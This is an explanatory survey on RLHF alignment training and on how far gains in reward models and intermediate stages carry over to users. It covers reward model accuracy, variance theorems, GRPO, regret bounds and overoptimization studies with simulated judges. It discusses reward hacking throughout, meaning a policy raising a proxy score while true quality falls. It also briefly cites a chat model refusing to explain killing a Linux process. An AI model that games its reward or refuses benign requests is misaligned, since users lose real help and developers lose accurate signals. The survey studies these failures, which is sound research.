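# Do gains in reward models and intermediate alignment stages reach the users of the released model?

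## The stages of alignment training and what is measured at each

Developers build an AI assistant in two phases. In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text. The resulting base model has a lot of knowledge but answers requests badly. In the second phase, called post-training or alignment training, developers adjust the model until it follows instructions, reasons well and declines harmful requests. This phase runs in stages, each with its own score.

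Developers raise those scores in the hope that users, who never see them, will get better answers from the released model. That hope depends on several separate assumptions, which are easier to see once the stages are described.

### From base model to release

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents one training run from start to finish. A team at Amazon put GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public base model with 106 billion parameters, through eight stages. Each stage trains the checkpoint (the saved weights) from the previous one. The team could compare its model with GLM-4.5-Air, the finished version that the base model's vendor had already released.

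In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first stage, the model learns to reproduce the assistant's side of example conversations. Rufus-Air used about nine million examples from public datasets, some written by other language models. The measure for this stage is the training loss, roughly how badly the model predicts the example responses. In a small case of the general problem, the loss kept falling through three passes over the data, but results on held-out benchmarks went flat within the first pass. The team therefore carried forward a checkpoint from the middle of the run instead of a later one with lower loss.

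The remaining stages use reinforcement learning. The model writes its own responses, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model in this role the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Reinforcement learning needs some responses to succeed, and SFT makes that possible. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes a model whose search queries were so malformed before SFT that every attempt failed the format check and the reward never changed. After brief SFT on a few hundred good examples, some attempts began to pass.

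Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can check the answer. When no program can, they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a learned model scores the answer's quality. Rufus-Air used both, and mixed them in some cases. The table gives scores on one benchmark per stage, in percent, before and after that stage.

| Stage | What supplies the reward | Benchmark | Before | After |
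|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Answer checkers | GPQA (expert-written science questions) | 68.2 | 73.5 |
| Coding | Tests run on the code | LiveCodeBench v6 (contest programming) | 68.6 | 75.9 |
| Instruction following | Checking programs and a language model judge | IFBench (checkable constraints on a response) | 63.8 | 77.8 |
| General agent | Rule-based checks | Tau2-Retail (customer service) | 74.0 | 83.8 |
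| Coding agent | Test suites | SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Search agent | A language model judge | BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| RLHF | A reward model | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing (win rate) | 38.6 | 53.0 |

Every row shows a benchmark that the stage was meant to improve, so the table is good evidence that training achieved its aims but much weaker evidence about side effects. Later stages update the same weights, and Chang and colleagues point out that the order of the stages does not protect earlier gains. The SWE-bench Verified score fell from 67.8 after the coding-agent stage to 65.6 in the final model, two stages later. A single sequence also can't distinguish a stage's own effects from those of the stages before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training the same models along five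 different paths, with some stages left out or swapped.

The order of stages varies between developers. *What Broke & Why* puts preference tuning before reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model, alternates short rounds of SFT with rounds of reinforcement learning. The Amazon team put RLHF last because a learned reward is the easiest kind to game, and they wanted to train the policy against one as briefly as possible.

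The developers themselves compared the final model with GLM-4.5-Air on twenty benchmarks, and it scored higher on nineteen. Another language model judged the Arena-Hard answers. No users took part in the evaluation, and the closest substitute was the language model that plays the customer in the Tau2 tests. A product built on the model's weights would also have a system prompt, filters and tools.

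### Preferences and the reward model

RLHF needs a reward model, a second model that scores responses in place of a human. To train one, developers first collect two responses to each prompt, and a person (or, often, another language model) marks the better one as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". The reward model then learns to give each response a single number, r, that tends to be higher for chosen responses than for rejected ones.

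The usual link between those numbers and the preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons. For responses A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point gap gives 88%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the training penalty for each pair as log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). With a one-point gap, the penalty is 0.31 if the pair is ranked correctly and 1.31 if it is ranked incorrectly.

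The formula uses only differences between scores, so a single score means nothing on its own. When Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over two public preference datasets, the chosen responses had an average score of 17.1 in one and −4.2 in the other. This gap is not evidence that the first dataset is better.

The standard measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of comparisons that it ranks as the reference labels do. Usually the team that builds the model measures this, using pairs held back from training or a public benchmark. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the usual maximum accuracy on held-out human preferences at 60 to 75%. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), the main evaluator agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of stories. The paper distinguishes this from agreement with people about what a policy writes after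 training against a reward model.

Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, write an assessment before they score. The one in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* report (2026) assesses the strengths and weaknesses of two responses, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. Developers test generative reward models much as they test other reward models. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained one and tracked its performance on two public benchmarks and an internal validation set before RLHF began.

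The Amazon team collected no new preferences and trained no reward model, instead using the open Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which also appears in the results of Malik and colleagues. In most of the Malik benchmark, a reward model must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gets 25%. The Skywork model averaged 78.4 over six domains, but it scored 94.0 on safety and only 50.0 on precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u". Consistent with that low score, the Amazon team dropped instruction-following prompts from the RLHF stage because the reward model couldn't reliably judge complex constraints. Average accuracy can therefore obscure the weakness that matters for a given use. Accuracy also depends only on which response scores highest, not on the size of the gap, so it doesn't measure the variance of the rewards.

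### What RLHF optimises

RLHF trains the policy, π, to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

over prompts x and the policy's own responses y. The first part is the proxy reward, the score from the reward model. The second part is a charge for drifting away from a reference policy π_ref, usually the SFT model. KL divergence takes each response that the policy writes, compares how likely it is under the policy and under the reference, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. It is zero when the two are identical.

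The number β sets the size of the penalty for drift. Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their training runs, so a KL divergence of 10 would lower the reward by half a point. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that is the difference between a 50% and a 62% preference. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) gives the usual reasons for the penalty, which are to preserve the model's language ability and to prevent reward hacking, meaning raising the proxy reward without raising the quality it is meant to measure. Rufus-Air's reasoning stage set the penalty to zero and took its reward from deterministic answer checkers, which leave less to exploit.

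Training is on-policy when the policy writes the responses it learns from, and off-policy when they come from elsewhere, such as a fixed dataset written by other models. Rufus-Air's RLHF stage was on-policy. The team took only the prompts from a public preference dataset, 75,815 of them, and the policy wrote new responses for the reward model to score. This distinction affects how to interpret reward model accuracy, which is nearly always measured on off-policy pairs. The responses in RewardBench 2 come from 20 models and some human writers, while in training the reward model scores responses from a single policy, and these keep changing as the policy learns from the scores.

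Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common shortcut that skips the separate reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook, derives it from the objective above. For the policy that solves that objective, the reward of any response equals β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The prompt term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because both responses answer the same prompt. The resulting loss on preference pairs contains only the policy and the reference, so the developer can train on the pairs directly and score the result on benchmarks. Tulu 3 8B, an open model, averaged 54.1 over nine tasks after SFT and 60.3 after DPO.

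### Best-of-N, and how to read a correlation

Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the policy, which is why researchers like it as a test. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

For each prompt in seven benchmarks, Malik and colleagues generated 16 responses from one fixed model and used each of 113 reward models to select one. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark results of the responses they selected.

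A correlation of 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means a falling straight line. Squaring the correlation gives R-squared, the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line fit on the other accounts for. The correlation here is 0.87, which gives an R-squared of 0.76, so the fit leaves about a quarter of the variation between reward models unexplained. Neither number gives the slope, so a ten-point gain in accuracy could correspond to a downstream gain of one point or eight. Both numbers also depend on the range of reward models compared. A high correlation is easy to get over a set that runs from terrible to excellent, and it may be of little help to a developer choosing between two good reward models.

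### Why developers score the parts

Developers measure intermediate stages mainly because of cost. No developer can train a complete model, release it and survey its users for every choice of dataset or learning rate. Rufus-Air's SFT stage alone occupied 512 GPUs for about 13 days, while scoring a reward model on RewardBench 2 means running it over a few thousand responses. Malik and colleagues say a good reward model benchmark should predict downstream performance and so save the expense of full experiments.

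Measuring each stage separately also helps to find faults, because a final score alone would show little more than that something was wrong. During Rufus-Air's coding stage, between 11% and 28% of responses in each batch hit the length limit and dropped out of training. The team noticed this through routine monitoring and doubled the limit, after which both the reward and the benchmark score kept rising. In trials for the RLHF stage, one set of prompts made the reward rise slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

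### Objective mismatch and the chain of assumptions

Lambert and Calandra call the worry about relying on these scores objective mismatch, a term they borrowed from model-based reinforcement learning. In that field, an agent such as a robot first learns a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions, then uses that model to plan. Developers train the model to predict accurately, but they want the agent to succeed at its task, and a more accurate model doesn't always make the agent more successful.

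Three parts of RLHF can become mismatched: reward model training, policy training and evaluation. Lambert and Calandra describe a link between each pair. The first is between the reward model and the policy, where a reward model that is easy to train against may still be a poor guide to quality. They consider this link the most open to engineering progress. The link between the reward model and evaluation concerns whether the reward matches the intended use of the model, which they call central. In their view, the link between the policy and evaluation contributes least to the mismatch, but its symptoms are the easiest to plot, as a reward curve that rises while test results do not.

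Their paper argues a position and measures none of these links. Its evidence is mostly examples, such as the Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. DPO, they argue, merges the reward model and the policy and so eases the first link, but leaves the choice of preference data and the evaluation as they were. (The term has a second use: Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, apply it to the gap between predicting text and serving a user's goals, which is the reason for alignment training in the first place.)

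All three links lie inside the developer's own process. To ask about users, the chain has to be longer:

reward model accuracy → true reward → test results of the final model → benefit to users

True reward here means the quality that the proxy reward is supposed to represent. Each arrow is an assumption that can fail while the others hold.

A more accurate reward model may not produce a policy with higher true reward, because it can rank the test pairs well and still misjudge the responses the policy learns to write. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models with comparable benchmark accuracy trained very different policies, one of which collapsed. A policy with higher true reward may not score higher in the final model's tests if those tests cover other tasks or rely on other judges. Chaudhari and colleagues note that the people who judge at evaluation may differ from the people whose labels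 trained the reward model. Better test results may not help users whose problems differ from those in the tests.

Reward model accuracy can be unrelated to user benefit even when each correlates fairly strongly with test results. Suppose both correlations are 0.7 over the same set of models, so each R-squared is 0.49. A positive correlation between accuracy and user benefit is guaranteed only if the two R-squared values add up to more than 1, and here they add up to 0.98.

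## What theory predicts about reward model accuracy and the trained model

The chain's first assumption is that a more accurate reward model produces a policy with higher true reward. Some theorists study how fast the true reward rises while a policy trains on a proxy, and others study how much true reward the policy can lose in the end.

### Accuracy and reward variance

The main result on speed comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. They compare a reward model's accuracy, measured against the true reward, with its reward variance. For a given prompt, the variance is

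Var = average over y ~ π of (r(x, y) − r̄)²

where r̄ is the average score of the policy's own responses to prompt x. Equivalently, it is half the average squared gap between the scores of two responses drawn independently from the policy.

Unlike accuracy, variance depends on how far apart the scores are. It also depends on the policy, because responses that the policy almost never generates add almost nothing to the variance. Multiplying every score by c multiplies the variance by c², so comparing reward models fairly requires putting their scores on a common scale first.

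A small example shows how one of the two properties can occur without the other. Suppose a policy has four possible answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them.

| Answer | Probability | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |
| c | 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| d | negligible | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Model A orders all six pairs correctly. Model B orders five correctly but wrongly ranks a above b. The average score under the policy is 0.986 for A and 0.15 for B. The variances are about 0.000044 and 0.0825, so B's is almost 1,900 times as large.

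Now train the policy. Give each answer its own adjustable number (a logit), and let the softmax function turn the logits into probabilities. Policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of responses that score above average, then move the true reward at an initial rate of

Σ π(y)² · (r(y) − r̄) · (r_true(y) − r̄_true)

The KL penalty has no effect at this point because its gradient is zero while the policy still equals the reference. For A, the terms for a, b and c are 0.00045, 0.00013 and 0.00010, which sum to about 0.0007. For B, they are 0.00375, −0.0048 and 0.00595, which sum to 0.0049. The true reward therefore initially rises about seven times faster with B, the less accurate reward model.

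On the three likely answers, A's scores equal the true rewards divided by 50, plus a constant, so A moves the policy in exactly the right direction but at a fiftieth of the speed. B's mistake about b does harm (the −0.0048), but the large gap B puts between c and every other answer outweighs that harm.

Training on the true reward starts about seven times faster than training on B, but if the same equations are run forward without a KL penalty, B overtakes before either policy's true reward reaches 0.6. B overtakes because the true reward sends most of the early gain to b, a mediocre answer that is already common, and the policy then has to unlearn it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves more generally that responses with mediocre proxy reward can attract probability and slow policy gradient for an arbitrarily long time, so a reward model that wrongly gives them low scores can speed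 up learning.

### The three theorems

Razin and colleagues first prove a minimum training time. Let t be the time until the average reward on a prompt has risen by γ, and let V be the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. Then

t ≥ [min(1 − exp(−γ/9), 1 − exp(−7/(3β))) / (8 L² J²)] · V^(−1/3)

L is the maximum response length and β is the KL coefficient. J measures how much the model's logits change when its weights change. The last factor matters most, because it makes the minimum time grow tenfold when the variance falls by a factor of 1,000. The bound applies whether γ measures proxy reward or true reward. Earlier work had shown that the gradient vanishes when the variance does. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives vanish too, so the gradient can't recover quickly.

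The bound is very loose as a forecast for an actual run. With responses of up to 512 tokens, 8L² alone is about two million. The bound is also only a minimum, so it does not imply that high variance makes training fast. *MMR1* (2025) does give a guarantee for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm, that the expected improvement is at least proportional to the variance. But that improvement is in the reward used for training, which may be the wrong thing to improve.

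The second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes the true reward take arbitrarily long to rise by γ, while some reward model with almost no accuracy makes it rise quickly. Razin and colleagues construct the slow reward model by ranking every response correctly but giving them all nearly equal scores. Their fast one gives the top score to a single good response and low scores to everything else, in nearly any order. The training time is then at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of that good response. A fuller version of the theorem covers almost any pair of accuracy values.

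This result shows only that such reward models can exist. Razin and colleagues stress that accurate reward models are not inherently bad for training, since at almost any level of accuracy some lead to fast training and others to slow training. Whether the reward models developers train resemble either construction is an empirical question.

The third theorem makes the best reward model depend on the starting policy. Take two good responses, and two reward models that each reward just one of them and score everything else at −1. A policy that often writes the first response and almost never the second will learn quickly from one reward model and hardly at all from the other. For a policy with the opposite habits, the order reverses. The proof gives both kinds of policy the same average true reward at the start, so the difference isn't due to one policy being better. It follows that no single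 ranking of reward models, such as a benchmark leaderboard, can be right for every policy. (A shared lineage between reward model and policy is a separate reason why the match may matter.)

Two simplifications limit these results. All three theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely small training steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. The second and third theorems also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for every possible response, as in the four-answer example. A tabular policy can't generalise, so learning to prefer a clear answer to one prompt doesn't teach it to prefer clear answers to other prompts. Only the minimum-time theorem covers policies that write one token at a time, as language models do.

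### Why best-of-N is different

None of this affects best-of-N sampling, where only the order of the scores matters. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method. In the four-answer example, a single sample has an average true reward of 0.30. Picking the higher-scoring of two samples raises this average to 0.47 with Model A but lowers it to 0.27 with Model B, because B misranks a and b, the most common pair of different answers.

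The same two reward models therefore rank in opposite orders under best-of-N and policy gradient. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and downstream results, but they measured it with best-of-N, the method for which theory predicts accuracy matters most, so it is weaker evidence about RLHF than a correlation that high would normally be.

### Tests on small language models

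Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, so no people judged the responses. They trained five proxy reward models on ArmoRM's labels, with the share of training pairs that came from the policy itself ranging from 100% to 0%. They made a sixth by dividing the true reward's scores by a thousand on half of the prompts. This preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt, so the sixth model is perfectly accurate, but its variance is very low, at 0.111 compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five trained models.

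Training used RLOO, a policy gradient algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The table shows how properties of the reward models correlated with the rise in reward after one epoch.

| Property of the reward model | Correlation with rise in proxy reward | Correlation with rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
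| On-policy accuracy | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.933 | −0.507 |
| Variance and accuracy, averaged | 0.676 | 0.940 |

The direction of the correlations fits the theory, and it makes sense that the combined measure does best, since a policy needs a reward signal that is both strong and accurate. But the evidence is weaker than the correlations make it look. Judging by the reported rank correlations, each figure is based on only six reward models, and the one built to have low variance has a lot of influence. On-policy accuracy and variance rank the five trained models in exactly the same order and correlate above 0.99, so a developer choosing among those five would have picked the same model by either measure. Only the model built to have low variance separates the two measures in this experiment.

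The 0.834 is also the highest value the paper reports for variance and true reward. Four variations, all with the smaller Pythia-1B, changed the fine-tuning data, the model that stood in for the true reward or the way of normalising scores. They gave 0.409, 0.259, 0.391 and 0.279. The combined measure was higher in all four, at 0.892, 0.286, 0.732 and 0.808. Razin and colleagues attribute the weakest results to reward models that happened to have similar variances. This is plausible, but it also means that variance may not help much when the candidates are alike.

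The results also depend on how long the policy is trained. In the software they used, a full pass over the prompts takes two epochs, so the correlations were measured halfway through the policy's first pass. In the first couple of epochs, some proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, accurate reward models regained their advantage. Under the proxies, the true reward levelled off sooner and in some cases could fall. Policies trained on accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

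### Algorithms that rescale rewards

One objection is that some training algorithms already correct for low reward variance. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a reward model's scores are close together, this division spreads them out.

In the four-answer example, the objection is correct and reverses the result. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation makes the true reward rise about six times faster with A than with B. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, this division leaves only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. Only the ranking then matters, and B at first makes the true reward fall because, although it orders five of the six pairs correctly, it is right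 on only 31% of the pairs of different answers that the policy samples.

But rescaling only helps when variance is low because the scores are close together. Variance is also low when the good response is rare, as in the third theorem. If a policy writes the only rewarded response once in 10,000 tries, a group of 16 responses will miss it 99.8% of the time. Every response in the group then gets the same score, which leaves nothing to rescale. For pass-or-fail rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that even after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the size of its update is still proportional to that standard deviation. Without the division, as in the variant Dr. GRPO, it is proportional to the variance. Rescaling therefore weakens the update's dependence on variance in this case but doesn't remove it.

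The other problem is noise, because a learned reward model makes small errors on every response and dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies them. Errors of around 0.05 would obscure A's gaps of 0.01 between likely answers but hardly matter next to B's gap of 0.9. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the squared error of GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the reward variance. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a matching experiment with a Bradley-Terry reward model, in which removing the division improved both the win rates and the diversity of the responses. However, removing the division also removes the correction for squeezed scores.

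Razin and colleagues ran GRPO with only four public reward models. They also trained the same three starting policies with RLOO, so the results can be compared. The first row of the table gives each reward model's accuracy on the original RewardBench, and the other rows give the increase in true reward (again ArmoRM's score).

| Starting policy | Algorithm | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
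|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B, after SFT | RLOO | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| | GRPO | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, after SFT | RLOO | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| | GRPO | 0.281 | 0.290 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | RLOO | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| | GRPO | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

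Under RLOO, the best reward model changes with the starting policy, and the benchmark leader is best only once. The results under GRPO are less clear. For the fine-tuned Llama model, the four results are within the variation between runs, and RM-Tulu-V2-8B no longer has the lead it had under RLOO.

Variance does not predict the true reward in these GRPO runs. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all three policies and, under both algorithms, produced the largest rise in its own score. It was also the least accurate on the policies' own responses, and its true gains were mediocre or worse. (The rise in its own score is partly an effect of units, since the same change in behaviour earns more points when the scores are more spread out.)

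The paper does not report a GRPO run with the constructed reward model, which would have been the most direct test. On the prompts where that model's scores are a thousandth of their normal size, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation should cancel the shrinkage almost completely. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) credits Razin and colleagues with showing experimentally that low variance slows GRPO, but their controlled comparison used RLOO. The published runs therefore leave open whether an accurate reward model with shrunken scores slows GRPO.

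Later papers try to increase reward variance. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* adjusts the scores of an existing reward model. *ReDit* (2025) adds random noise to discrete rewards and cites the variance theorems as support, but the theorems don't obviously support this. If the noise averages zero and is unrelated to the response, it raises the measured variance without changing the expected policy gradient. Noise may help for other reasons, but the variance in the theorems comes from differences in the reward model's scores for different responses. Razin and colleagues also tried multiplying the rewards, which did not change the trends in preliminary experiments.

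### How much true reward a proxy can lose

The second line of theory concerns the policy that training ends with. Its central quantity is regret, the true reward of the best possible policy minus the true reward of the policy produced by optimising the proxy.

A reward model can be almost perfectly accurate on the starting policy's responses and still cause very large regret. Suppose Model C scores a, b and c at their true rewards but gives d, the worst answer, a score of 2, and the starting policy produces d with a probability of one in a million. Accuracy on that policy's responses will be close to 100%, because d almost never appears. The policy that maximises the RLHF objective has probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). With β = 0.05, d becomes about 4,850 times as likely as c, and the true reward falls to nearly −1. With β = 0.2, d appears about once in 900 responses,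 and the true reward is 0.85. The KL penalty can therefore prevent the failure, but only if β is large enough to counter an error that nobody has yet observed.

Given the results on speed, a policy gradient run that samples a few responses per prompt would probably never find d, so short training protects against rare errors. This protection is weaker for a real language model than for a tabular one, because a language model that finds a trick on one prompt can apply it to many others.

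*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) proves a regret bound that shrinks with the square root of the amount of preference data and grows with a coverage term. This term is large when the best policy generates responses that the data-collecting policies rarely generated. More labels on common responses do little to help with responses that are rare in the data.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A developer could safely optimise such a proxy without limit, but the paper shows that unhackable proxies usually don't exist, even among those that only leave out some terms of the true reward or ignore fine distinctions.

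Since perfect safety is unavailable, the size of the mismatch matters. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measures it as an angle. The paper studies Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function is a list of numbers, one for each action in each state. A policy can be written as a list of the same length that records how often the agent takes each action in each state. The policy's expected reward is the dot product of the two lists. After a projection that removes irrelevant differences, the angle between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

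Ranking all policies correctly is a stronger condition than ranking all responses correctly. In the four-answer example, suppose one policy always gives answer a, and another gives c 60% of the time and d 40% of the time. The mixed policy has a true reward of 0.2, and the policy that always gives a has a true reward of 0. Model A ranks every single answer correctly, but it scores the mixed policy at 0.2 and the other at 0.98, so it ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Model B ranks them correctly. Its angle from the true reward is about 18.5 degrees, while A's is about 28.

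The geometry also explains why true reward can rise and then fall. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat faces. Training starts inside and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, this raises the true reward too. When the path reaches a face, it turns to follow the surface, and the new direction may lower the true reward while the proxy keeps rising. Longer training leads to more turns, and a larger angle makes each turn more likely to lower the true reward.

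Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in grid worlds, random environments and tree-shaped environments, using proxies at varying distances from the true reward. True reward eventually fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure depends on the mix of environments and proxies they sampled, so it is not an estimate of how often RLHF fails. However, experiments on language models with a simulated judge show the same rise and fall.

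They also derive a stopping rule for a developer who knows that the angle is at most θ. The rule stops training once the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour drops below sin(θ) times the size of the proxy reward vector. At 30 degrees, that is half of the maximum possible rate. The rule prevented a fall in true reward in every experiment, but it is pessimistic because it stops as soon as further training would lower at least one possible true reward within the angle. On average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

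A companion result bounds the regret, which is the loss compared with the best policy. For reward functions of length one, the regret is at most the diameter of the policy shape minus the product of cos(θ) and the distance travelled. The bound is small when the policy has moved a long way on a well-aligned proxy, but it guarantees almost nothing when the policy has barely moved.

Either result would be difficult to apply to a language model. The environments had at most a few hundred states, and the researchers computed policies by exact planning instead of learning them from samples. For a model with billions of possible responses, even the distance travelled would be hard to calculate. The rule also needs an upper limit on θ, and its guarantee fails if that limit is too low. Reward model accuracy can't provide the limit because it doesn't measure the size of the gaps between rewards. Karwowski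 and colleagues suggest estimating θ from a costly but trusted measure of true reward, such as expert judgment.

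## Experiments with a simulated judge of true quality

In theory, a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy, but the theorems don't establish how often this happens with language models. Finding out requires measuring the true reward repeatedly during training, and collecting human judgments at every step would cost too much. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that most studies therefore use a second, powerful reward model in place of human judges.

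Researchers call the simulated judge the gold reward model. As with ArmoRM in the experiments by Razin and colleagues, its scores count as the true reward, proxies learn from its labels, and the policy trains against a proxy alone. Researchers can easily run the gold model to score any checkpoint. They usually choose one much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture, so the gold model should also be too complex for the proxy to capture.

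### How the gold score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that keeps each update small.

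The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas describe the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Gao and colleagues fitted a and b to the data, separately for each method. Roughly, a is the rate at which optimisation pays off early on, and b is the rate at which the proxy's errors eat into the gain. With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back where it started at about 2.7 times that distance. (The second formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

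For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 samples, and 16 samples give 79% of the maximum gain. With coefficients like these, a best-of-16 test like the one Malik and colleagues used would end long before overoptimization began.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then found that it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

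Larger proxies had smaller values of b. In the reinforcement learning runs, the proxy's size barely affected a, so nearly all of the benefit of a larger proxy came from a later and higher peak. More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, while training four times on the same data did not help.

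One result bears on whether a reward model's test score predicts the outcome. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would hold up equally well under optimisation, whether the loss came from a large model or from a lot of data. The best-of-1,000 results gave this what they call weak support. However, the proxies were very alike, sharing an architecture and a source of labels and differing only in size and data.

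The other changes had smaller effects:

- A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.
- Adding a KL penalty to PPO worked like stopping early. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.
- PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy score, so the same KL divergence can mean very different amounts of optimisation. PPO's gold score also peaked higher.

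### Why the gold score falls

Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting responses with a high proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The expected gain in gold score is a fixed share of the gain in proxy score,

share = Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

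If the share is fixed and positive, the gold score always rises with the proxy score, but more slowly. The gold score can fall only if the errors get worse as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that learned from data in which longer answers were better. The proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Dai and colleagues measured this kind of error. They split the responses that a policy wrote during RLHF into familiar ones, which stayed within the word choices of the proxy reward model's training data, and unfamiliar ones, which did not. They then paired each response with one from the starting policy and checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same one. The two agreed on 75.9% of the pairs with familiar responses, about the same as on the proxy's ordinary test set, but on only 58.1% of the pairs with unfamiliar ones.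 Unfamiliar responses became more common as training went on, so a developer who measured accuracy only before training would have missed the drop.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a simulated judge to test accuracy itself as a predictor. They pooled eight public preference datasets and made ten versions of the training data, swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a different share of the examples in each. They trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each version. Then they optimised the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each reward model, with best-of-1,280 and with PPO, on 2,733 prompts from RewardBench.

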